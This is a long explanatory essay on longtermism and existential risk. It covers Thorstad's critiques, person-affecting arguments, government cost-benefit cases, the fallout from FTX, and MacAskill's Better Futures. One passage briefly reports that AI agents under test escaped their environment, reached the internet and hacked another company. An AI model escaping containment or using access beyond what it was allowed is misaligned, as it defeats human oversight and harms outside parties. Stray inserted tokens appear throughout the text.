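Another mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the dangers that a project does nothing about. A vaccine programme might save humanity from a pandemic only for a war to destroy it in the following century. Thorstad recalculated Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for their $250 billion programme, which they assumed would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In their Model 3, that risk is between 0.00005 and 0.00014 a century. Using the higher figure, the calculation goes as follows:

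1. The programme lowers this century's risk by 0.01 × 0.00014 = 0.0000014.
2. Ten billion people live for 10¹² years between them in a century. If the total risk stays at 20%, surviving this century is worth 10¹² ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10¹² years of life.
3. The programme saves 0.0000014 × 5 × 10¹² = 7 million years of life.
4. Each year of life costs $250 billion ÷ 7 million, or about $36,000.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own answer was $18. The next table gives the full range for Model 3 under different assumptions.

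| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| 20% total risk; programme works in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 20% total risk; programme works only in this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% total risk; programme works in every century | $18 to $50 |
| 1% total risk; programme works only in this century | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The pandemic programme still beats Thorstad's global health benchmark of $100 per year of life if the total risk is 1% and the programme's effects last forever. If it protects only the present century, it falls far short of the benchmark at either level of risk, though many governments would still consider $5,000 good value. Thorstad is surely right that a health programme paid for today won't prevent outbreaks a million years from now. His 20% risk figure is much more debatable. He uses it because many longtermists accept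 figures close to it, but a longtermist who expects a lower risk can reject the most damaging results.

The remaining mistake is that estimates of future lives are usually based on how many people a planet could support, rather than how many are likely to live there. Women worldwide had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In many rich countries the average is well below two. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate was 100 trillion. By their other figures, AI safety does more good than bednets only if more than about 25 billion future lives are at stake, so under Geruso and Spears's projections the two would do roughly equal good.

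Thorstad considers two reasons why births might recover. Groups with large families may come to make up more of the population, but their birth rates are falling too, and their children don't always want large families. Technology may make raising children easier, but washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. He also revises Tarsney's model of space settlement, in which people never stop expanding. If settlers instead take about a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on to the next, research into survival beats the public health programme only if catastrophes happen less often than about once every 69,000 years, compared with about once every 7,400 years in Tarsney's model.

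Predicting a birth rate of 1.66 children per woman for two thousand years is a bold forecast, and anyone who distrusts long-range forecasts should distrust it too. Even a 1% chance that humanity fills the Earth for a million years would add a trillion expected lives. Thorstad does show that the assumption of a large future population needs its own argument. He notes that the possibility of digital minds might provide one, because people could program them to multiply. His argument also implies that persuading people to have more children could matter as much as preventing extinction, which many effective altruists might not welcome.

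### Does a small chance of lasting safety suffice?

Thorstad's critics mostly accept his algebra but object to using a single value of *r*. *Extinction risk and longtermism* starts from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the true rate was at least ten times lower. At 0.01% a year, the chance rises to 37%. Someone who considers the two rates equally likely should therefore estimate the chance at about 18%, some 4,000 times higher than Stern's rate alone implies.

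Uncertainty about existential risk can increase the value of reducing it, but the uncertainty has to be about later centuries. In Thorstad's simplest model, the risk *r* is the same every century, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains *fv* whatever *r* is, where *v* is the value of one century. Being unsure of *r* therefore changes nothing. But suppose that the risk is 20% this century and is equally likely to stay at 20% or fall to 0.1% afterwards. The rest of the future is then worth the average of 4*v* and 999*v*, about 500*v*, and a 10% cut in this century's risk gains about 10*v*. That is a hundred times the gain if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.2*v*. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extended Thorstad's model to let the risk vary over time in more realistic ways.

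Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, turned this into a general rule. If there is even a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high, he argued, then they are high in expectation, no matter how many other models imply that they are low. On this view, Thorstad has to show that a time of perils is extremely unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argued that if there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding one catastrophe, Thorstad's objection makes reducing existential risk only 100 times less valuable. He thought a factor of 100 hardly mattered because the future could contain 10⁵² people or more.

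Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replied in December that people shouldn't assign probabilities like 1% without evidence. He invented a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and said he might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For a time of perils to produce astronomical value, the risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. If each of these four claims had a 1 in 10 chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 1 in 10,000.

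He also warned longtermists against using the same reply repeatedly. They might lose a factor of 100 for doubts about lasting safety, another for doubts about population, and more for doubts about fanaticism. In *Beyond longtermism*, a book manuscript, he calls his strategy "shedding zeroes", because several objections together may remove an advantage that no single objection could.

In the comments, Chappell answered that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of carols was nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He is right about the comparison, because people have strong and lasting reasons to make themselves safer and no reason to arrange compulsory carols. But anyone who believes in lasting safety still has to say how likely it is and how low the risk would be. In the example with two dangerous centuries, a 10% cut gained 160*v*, and a 1%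 chance of that is worth 1.6*v*. That is sixteen times the gain under constant risk, but it is not astronomical. If the later risk were one in a million a century, a 1% chance would be worth 160*v*. Assuming a safer future raises the expected gain only if the probability of that future doesn't fall just as fast.

How much a small chance of safety helps also depends on the project. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 99% chance that it never falls. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme, if it worked only in this century, would cost about $2,100 to $5,900 per year of life. Raising the chance of safety to 10% would cut the cost to between $220 and $620, still more than the best global health programmes cost. With the 1% chance, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety implies that $1 billion would save 8.5 million lives, 34 times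 as many as the same amount spent on bednets. Chappell's argument therefore works for AI safety but not for this pandemic programme, although Greaves and MacAskill had the least data on AI safety of all their cases.

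## The case for reducing risk for the sake of people alive today, from 2021

Thorstad and his critics disagree about how many people the future is likely to hold. Their dispute is irrelevant to anyone who thinks that people who may never exist have no claim on us, because on that view the size of the future is not a reason to prevent extinction. Some effective altruists argue that the danger to people alive today justifies most of the same work anyway. Whether they are right depends partly on who is paying, because a government may already spend millions of dollars to save one life, while a donor can save one for a few thousand by buying bednets.

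### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct harms the people alive at the time, who lose the rest of their lives and may die in pain. Once humanity is extinct, nobody is left to be harmed, but all the lives that could have followed never happen. Suppose everyone alive today freely decided to have no children, and machines looked after the last of them in comfort. Nobody would die early, yet humanity would be gone in little more than a century. On the total view, this would be one of the worst things that could happen. Someone who shares Jan Narveson's neutrality about making happy people would find much less wrong with it.

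In 2003 Bostrom considered how a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should think about existential risk. Sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a loss of 240 billion years of life. He thought this was a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be "a very important but not completely dominating concern" for such a utilitarian, and people would have to work out in detail where they could do the most good.

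He added that better medicine might allow some people now alive to survive until humanity settles space, and then to live for perhaps billions of years. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. If this is possible, extinction would deprive people alive today of far more than 40 years each. Dying of old age before the medicine arrives would do the same, so a person-affecting utilitarian has a reason to speed up its development.

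Suppose that 1% of the people now alive die each year, and that humanity has a 50% chance of reaching this future. Raising that chance by one percentage point would justify waiting only about two years, since a longer delay would deprive more of today's people of this future than the added safety would save. Bostrom's total utilitarian would wait more than 10 million years for the same gain.

Person-affecting views also have difficulties, including what Parfit named the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and a leak kills thousands of people 300 years later. The policy also changed which couples met and when they conceived, so none of the victims would otherwise have been born. If their lives were worth living, the policy did not make them worse off, yet few people would call it harmless. Bostrom accepted that, on the view he was describing, an action's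 effect on who will exist gives us no general moral reason to act.

Neutrality about new people can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a couple can have no child, have a fairly happy child, or take a vitamin first so that the same child will be very happy. If adding a happy person is exactly as good as not adding one, both births are as good as no birth, and so as good as each other. But the vitamin clearly makes the child's life better. A defender of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that having a child and having none cannot be ranked, rather than that they are equally good. But then she can't claim that an empty future is just as good as a full one.

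None of this proves the total view, which has an awkward result too. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Many small claims against one large one

Someone can accept that future people matter and still hold the anti-aggregative view that small benefits, however many people receive them, cannot outweigh a much more serious claim. For example, if a hospital could use its last dose of a drug either to save one patient's life or to cure a million mild headaches, many people would save the patient, and would still do so if there were a billion headaches.

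If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, then on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers each living person's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. A child who sleeps without a bednet where malaria is common has far more at stake when a donor chooses between bednets and AI safety. She would have a stronger complaint if the donor chose AI safety than any one person would have if the donor chose bednets. People who may never exist seem to have the weakest complaint.

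But the victims of a catastrophe would lose their whole lives, which is very different from having a headache. Governments also routinely add up small chances of death, for instance when they pay for crash barriers that will save a few unknown drivers out of millions. People who buy bednets don't know which child they will save either. Someone who refused to add up small chances might have to spend the entire road safety budget on one patient whose name she knew.

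The objector can answer that crash barriers and bednets will almost certainly save lives, while a donation to AI safety almost certainly won't. This is the earlier worry about tiny probabilities, and it applies less to a government that funds so many safety measures that some are bound to save lives.

### What a government would pay

Before 2021, 80,000 Hours had already made a simple version of the case based on people alive today. If extinction has a 3% chance in the next century and would kill ten billion people, the expected number of deaths is 300 million, probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause over the same period. This compares the sizes of the problems but doesn't show how much a given amount of money would reduce each one.

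In October 2021 Carl Shulman, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, based the case on what governments already pay to save lives. According to the notes to the podcast *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save a citizen, so the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. The argument did not depend on strong longtermism, and 80,000 Hours notes that Shulman was not excited by that view.

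Economists derive such figures from what people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, an amount called the value of a statistical life. The United States has about 330 million people, so reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 330,000 American lives, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each.

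In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley used much more cautious assumptions. They considered global catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, out of a population of under nine billion, and used the lowest value of a life in the US Department of Transportation's range. They also assumed that the government pays immediately but the benefit arrives ten years later. The table applies their assumptions one at a time to the $3.3 trillion.

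| Assumption added | Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies; $10 million per life; immediate benefit | $3.3 trillion |
| Only five people in nine die | $1.8 trillion |
| Each life is worth $7 million | $1.3 trillion |
| Benefits lose 7% of their value for each year of delay | $650 billion |
| Only Americans already alive in 2025 count | $520 billion |

(Because they round along the way, their own last two figures are $646 billion and $517 billion.)

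They estimated the danger mostly from Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of being killed in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They admit that the risk may be lower in the coming decade than in later ones.

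They then costed a ten-year programme:

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176 billion |
| A national system to detect new pathogens in rivers and sewage | $122 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
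| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| **Total** | **About $320 billion** |

Shulman and Thornley assumed a cautiously high cost of $400 billion, which is still less than the benefit to Americans already alive. By this reckoning, even a selfish American should want the government to pay. They consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1. With that estimate, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

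The weakest part of the calculation is the estimated reduction in risk. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. That reduction sounds modest, at about a twentieth of the risk they estimate, but they do not derive it from evidence about the individual measures. The result is also close under some other ways of valuing lives. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the 0.1-percentage-point reduction is worth about $412 billion. At $50,000, a figure American researchers often use, the programme as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test.

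Treating all these measures as one programme also hides how different they are. Pandemic measures cost about $300 billion of the $320 billion, although pandemics account for only a small part of the estimated risk. Shulman and Thornley have separate and better evidence for this spending. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points a year is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost annually. Pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century, so this argument doesn't depend on forecasting something unprecedented. The AI and nuclear measures cost only about $20 billion. At $646 billion for each 0.1 percentage points, they would have to reduce the risk by only about 1 in 32,000 to be worth their cost.

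### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley give another reason to leave future people out of the calculation. They argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks, pay scientists not to develop new technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would soon remove such a government. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use, avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens will pay to protect themselves.

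They also claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one guided by strong longtermism. The best work on AI and pandemics passes both tests, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their invented figures, an engineered virus has a 10% chance of escaping into the population and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of escape would remove half a percentage point. If an early warning system had already halved the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a point.

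This is a plausible account of diminishing returns, but the difference covered by "almost" can still be very large. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, a difference in risk of 0.01 percentage points between the two policies amounts to ten billion lives in expectation. A strong longtermist who accepts the compromise must do so mainly because the more ambitious policy is politically impossible, or because she thinks it would be wrong to force it on other people.

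The two policies differ most over refuges, well-equipped shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. In a catastrophe that killed everyone else, a refuge for 10,000 people would save about one person in 800,000. That is poor value for the taxpayers left outside, but the refuge might save humanity's future. A strong longtermist government would also pay for AI and pandemic measures too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. It might take some of the money from nuclear policy, because a nuclear war could kill billions but is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

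Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to spend on refuges and similar projects. People will pay for causes that don't benefit them, and regulators sometimes take this willingness into account. The US Department of Justice, for example, has considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute an average of $5 a year each for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on these projects.

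They find some encouragement in a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber. Only 23% of participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. This rose to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement in a survey, so the study is weak evidence of how much tax people would pay for a shelter they would never use.

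### Would a donor do better to buy bednets?

A measure can be good value for the American government and still be a poor choice for a donor. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected five million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. At their preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 each, which is still several times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

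In August 2022 Eli Lifland compared the two causes on the assumption that only present people matter. In Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), the calculation for AI begins with an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending lasts 30 years, that the cut is relative, and that the risk is Ord's 10%:

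$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 0.1 × 0.01) = $375 per life

For pandemics, he started with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme, which would save a life for about $104,000. He then supposed that the best work might be about a hundred times as cost-effective, partly because it would also prevent smaller pandemics, and settled on $1,000 per life.

Commenters on Nanda's essay, discussed below, made their own guesses about the cost of reducing extinction risk. The table converts these and other estimates into the cost of saving one person alive now.

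| Estimate | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI safety, according to Lifland | $375 |
| Preventing pandemics, according to Lifland | $1,000 |
| Preventing extinction, at $10 billion for each 0.1 points | $1,250 |
| Bednets and similar programmes, according to GiveWell | $4,500 |
| Preventing extinction, at $100 billion for each 0.1 points | $12,500 |
| AI safety, using Greaves and MacAskill's figures | $12,500 |
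| Shulman and Thornley's programme, if it removes 0.5 points of risk | $16,000 |
| The same programme, if it removes 0.1 points | $80,000 |

Some estimates for existential risk are above GiveWell's figure and others are below it, and none is based on measured results. Lifland concluded that the two causes were about equally cost-effective, meaning within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other. He also gave a very rough figure of $450 for saving the equivalent of a human life through animal welfare work, so a donor who stops counting future people may find that her money would do more good helping chickens than going to either cause.

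Further donations probably do less good than these averages suggest. One commenter guessed that after the first $1 billion spent on existential risk, each dollar does only a tenth to a hundredth as much good. That would raise Lifland's figure for AI to between $3,750 and $37,500, and bednets would often be the better choice. Another commenter pointed out that people alive today will die and be replaced over the century. Most victims of a catastrophe in 2090 would not have been born at the time of the donation, so the narrowest person-affecting views would not count them.

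A donor who cares only about present people can still reasonably choose AI safety if she thinks the danger is high and close, and knows of an unusually good project. Showing that the government should spend more isn't enough to justify that choice. Self-interest also gives her little reason to work on the problem herself. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the 40-year career in AI safety considered earlier would save an expected 320 living people, but would lower the researcher's own chance of dying by only 1 in 25 million.

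### Leaving the far future out of the public case

Some effective altruists asked whether newcomers needed to hear about the far future at all. Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety, considered the usual discussion of future generations an unnecessary distraction. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, published in February 2022, he argued that people had enough reason to work on reducing existential risk if they believed that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in their lifetime, and engineered diseases at least a 0.1% chance.

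Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander agreed in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), telling readers under about 50 that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought this would persuade more people than asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* similarly held that existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

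Alexander accepted that the two ways of thinking can lead to different choices. Suppose a government can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for present people, but a longtermist would choose to remove the risk of war. He thought such choices hardly ever arise in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He expected $30 million spent on existential risk to do much better than that. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious, since some effective altruists had proposed a fund that they hoped would do only somewhat better.

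Lifland also worried about honesty. If people promote existential risk work because of the size of the future, but tell recruits that the danger to their families is reason enough, the recruits may choose careers for reasons that don't hold up. In the comments on Lifland's essay, Alexander said his own view depended on extinction being "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths", which his original essay had not mentioned.

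Nanda also made some concessions in the comments on *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. He guessed that work on ordinary disasters might be 3 to 30 times less effective at preventing extinction than work aimed directly at it. A commenter replied that if a week's reading about longtermism could persuade people to switch to work ten times as valuable, introductory courses should obviously keep that reading. Nanda agreed with keeping some of it, as long as it came after existential risk and nobody implied that the case for reducing existential risk depended on longtermism.

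Critics outside the movement suspected that effective altruists already chose their words for their appeal. An essay in Salon (2022) treated MacAskill's search for a definition of longtermism as a marketing question. It suggested "potentialism" as a better name, arguing that the real aim was to fulfil humanity's supposed potential in space.

MacAskill replied to Alexander that he wanted to promote both ideas. He cited surveys in which educated members of the public responded about equally well to messages about existential risk and about future generations. But those surveys did not test Alexander's warning that AI might kill the reader. MacAskill's better argument was that people should promote their goals and not just the current means of achieving them. For example, some 1970s environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power, and their movement kept opposing it even though it is one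 of the best sources of clean energy. If AI progress slowed and the danger lessened, people who had joined only to save their own lives might leave, while a longtermist would look for another way to protect the future.

He also thought much of the future's value could be lost without anyone dying, if people kept control of AI but used it to make bad values permanent. Someone worried only about extinction in her lifetime might do nothing about this. Some people who learned how powerful AI could be might also want it sooner. Suppose two people agree that a new AI system has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 98% chance of curing ageing. A 75-year-old who cares only about people alive now may want to build it at once, before she and millions of others die of old age. A longtermist with the same estimates would wait for decades if that made the system safer.

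## Priorities after the collapse of FTX, 2022–2026

Longtermism reached its largest audience in August 2022, when William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers, and *Time* magazine put effective altruism on its cover. The movement then had two very large funders for work on the long-term future, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, but FTX's collapse left only Open Philanthropy by mid-November.

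### The argument at its peak

In the book, MacAskill recommends two ways of helping future generations. People can make civilisation more likely to survive, or they can change its course while its values and institutions are still easy to change. To judge a possible change, he multiplies three factors:

- **Significance:** how much value the new state of affairs adds while it lasts
- **Persistence:** how long it lasts
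- **Contingency:** the share of that time during which it would not have existed anyway

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaigner can get one of two clauses into a new constitution, and either would last 500 years. A free speech clause would add 2 units of value a year, but someone else would have added it 50 years later, so its contingency is 50 ÷ 500, or 0.1. An animal welfare clause would add only 1 unit a year, but nobody else would ever have proposed it.

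- Free speech: 2 × 500 × 0.1 = 100 units
- Animal welfare: 1 × 500 × 1 = 500 units

The campaigner should choose animal welfare, although free speech matters twice as much in any given year.

MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he argues was not an inevitable result of economic progress and might never have happened without a particular campaign. If he is right, a few people changed the world's values for centuries. If industrialisation would have ended slavery soon afterwards anyway, the campaigners still spared many people terrible suffering, but their effect on the distant future was much smaller. Historians can use records to debate this case, but somebody choosing a reform today has to guess its persistence and contingency in advance. If both guesses are ten times too high, the estimate of the reform's long-term value will be 100 times too high.

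### What disappeared with FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its customers were missing about $8 billion because Sam Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm use their deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. According to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, his 25-year prison sentence badly damaged the reputation of effective altruism, since he had been one of the movement's most visible donors.

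The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The fund reported committing about $160 million by September (ChainCatcher's figure was higher) and probably paid out about $100 million, so roughly $60 million in promised grants may have gone unpaid. The movement lost far more in expected future grants. The fund had said it might spend as much as $1 billion in 2022 alone, more than twice what effective altruists had spent on all causes in 2019. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, also agreed to return to FTX's creditors about $27 million that it had already received.

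The damage to trust outlasted the court case. Zachary Robinson, who took charge of Effective Ventures' American arm after the collapse and now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, later criticised the decision to give someone who had been imprisoned for financial crimes a role with real influence over money and philanthropy. He wrote that a recent fraud conviction would disqualify anyone from a finance job at the Centre. Participation in the Centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that it then rose by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%. The Centre's figures cover only its own programmes, so they are weak evidence about people who left the movement altogether.

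### Did maximising lead to the fraud?

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was broadly willing to take the bet repeatedly. Each bet raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten bets the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that any Earth survives is only 1 in 840. This is the devil's bargain that Beckstead and Thomas described, with much worse odds on each trade.

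It is unclear whether Sam Bankman-Fried was trying to maximise expected value when he ran FTX. In October 2026 an essay in The New Republic argued that longtermism had helped him to rationalise extreme conclusions, because a dollar spent on saving a life today seems wasted if it might save thousands or millions of lives later. The same essay also said that he used altruism as a cover for seeking wealth and power, and cited his own admission to a journalist after the collapse. If he was sincere, his crimes are an example of what critics of the movement had feared, but if he was only pretending to care about the future, they tell us little about people who sincerely maximise expected value.

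Even if Sam Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to do the most good, he had strong reasons not to steal. The theft harmed customers, exposed charities to demands for repayment and discredited the causes he said he supported. A complete calculation would have counted these harms, but he was the one calculating, and he stood to gain by leaving them out. A firm rule against fraud protects other people from this kind of error, honest or not, and effective altruism's introductory material had always endorsed such rules.

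The fraud is relevant to how effective altruism was organised, because effective altruists had relied on one fortune to fund a large part of their plans. Cremer had called for the movement to depend less on its donors before anyone knew that this fortune was built on stolen money. The fraud does not affect whether a small reduction in extinction risk is worth more than a bednet, because the soundness of an argument does not depend on who makes it.

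### Which institutions survived

The field lost its newest big donor when FTX collapsed in 2022, but the collapse does not explain the most famous closure that followed. Oxford University closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the field's first research institute, on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed a long conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from raising funds or hiring staff in 2020, two years before FTX collapsed. The Global Priorities Institute, the field's main home in academic philosophy, closed in 2025.

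Open Philanthropy became more important because its rival was gone. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it tried to attract donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If it succeeds, the field will depend less on one couple, which is one of the changes its critics had asked for.

80,000 Hours changed more, announcing in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well. All twelve posts it published in its newsletter from 24 September to 30 November 2026 were about AI (80,000 Hours, 2026), and in one it urged readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety. The organisation once taught graduates to compare problems such as malaria and factory farming, but it now mostly helps them choose how to work on AI.

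The movement's money is more widely spread than its career advice. Robinson told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He gave no totals, but the claim fits the figures for 2019, when global health received more than four times as much as AI. GiveWell's donors are a large part of the reason. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Peter Singer writes that they have given more than $2.6 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities, which will save more than 340,000 lives. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he gives the same number of lives but only $1.4 billion. The smaller sum works out at about $4,100 a life and the larger at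 about $7,600. The difference may be because the larger sum includes programmes that do other kinds of good.

Members' opinions also vary more than those in the newsletter. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, in which 61% would use the movement's resources to relieve the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that concern about AI has since grown greatly inside and outside the movement. This makes the survey hard to use as a guide to opinion in 2026. Someone who now expects dangerous AI within five years might count AI safety as relieving present suffering, and so answer differently even if her priorities had not changed.

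### AI as a danger to people alive now

In the 2010s, effective altruists usually explained their interest in AI by pointing to the size of the future. They now more often point to how soon the danger may come and how likely it is. This changed largely because AI systems became far more capable and began to do alarming things. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. In September an employee of Anthropic, another leading AI company, resigned and claimed that researchers there believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

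Singer has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction, but he now thinks that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question, because AI could do extreme harm without killing everyone. He mentions Bill Gates's warning that AI might cause a billion deaths. If the chance of that were 1%, the expected toll would be ten million people, which would be worth preventing even without considering future generations.

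The case for reducing existential risk is easier to accept when it rests on the danger being near, but MacAskill had already warned Alexander that people recruited this way might leave if the danger receded. The incidents of 2026 show that a company can lose control of its agents during a test, but not how likely such a loss is to end in extinction or how much a donation would reduce that chance.

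There is even some doubt about whether the movement's past influence has reduced existential risk. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. That is more than a tenth of the $260 million it had directed to AI risk by October 2022, if the grant counts towards that total. Effective altruists also helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic in the hope that people who understood the danger would control the technology. If competition between the two companies has made AI advance faster, some of the money and talent meant to reduce the risk may have increased it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that money and talent, which makes this an instance of the complex cluelessness that Greaves illustrated with bednets.

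### Better Futures

MacAskill meanwhile took up the other theme of *What We Owe the Future*, improving the future if humanity survives. He moved to Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, and in August 2025 it released the essay series *Better Futures*. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates two goals. "Surviving" means avoiding any early catastrophe that would leave the future worth almost nothing, including a takeover by machines whose existence has no value, even if they let people live. "Flourishing" means how good the future is if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a percentage of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

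If *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* is the value of the future if humanity survives, then:

- Expected value of the future = *S* × *F*
- Gain from making survival certain = (1 − *S*) × *F*
- Gain from making the surviving future as good as possible = *S* × (1 − *F*)

MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century (*S*) above 80% and the value of a surviving future (*F*) below 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, certain survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and perfect flourishing would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The next table gives his three examples, then three less favourable to his argument.

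| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Flourishing gain ÷ survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |

Flourishing is a larger problem than survival whenever the value of surviving futures, as a percentage of the best one, is lower than the chance of survival. MacAskill accepts in his forum summary, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If surviving futures are worth 10% of the best one, the two problems are equal in size when the chance of catastrophe is 90%.

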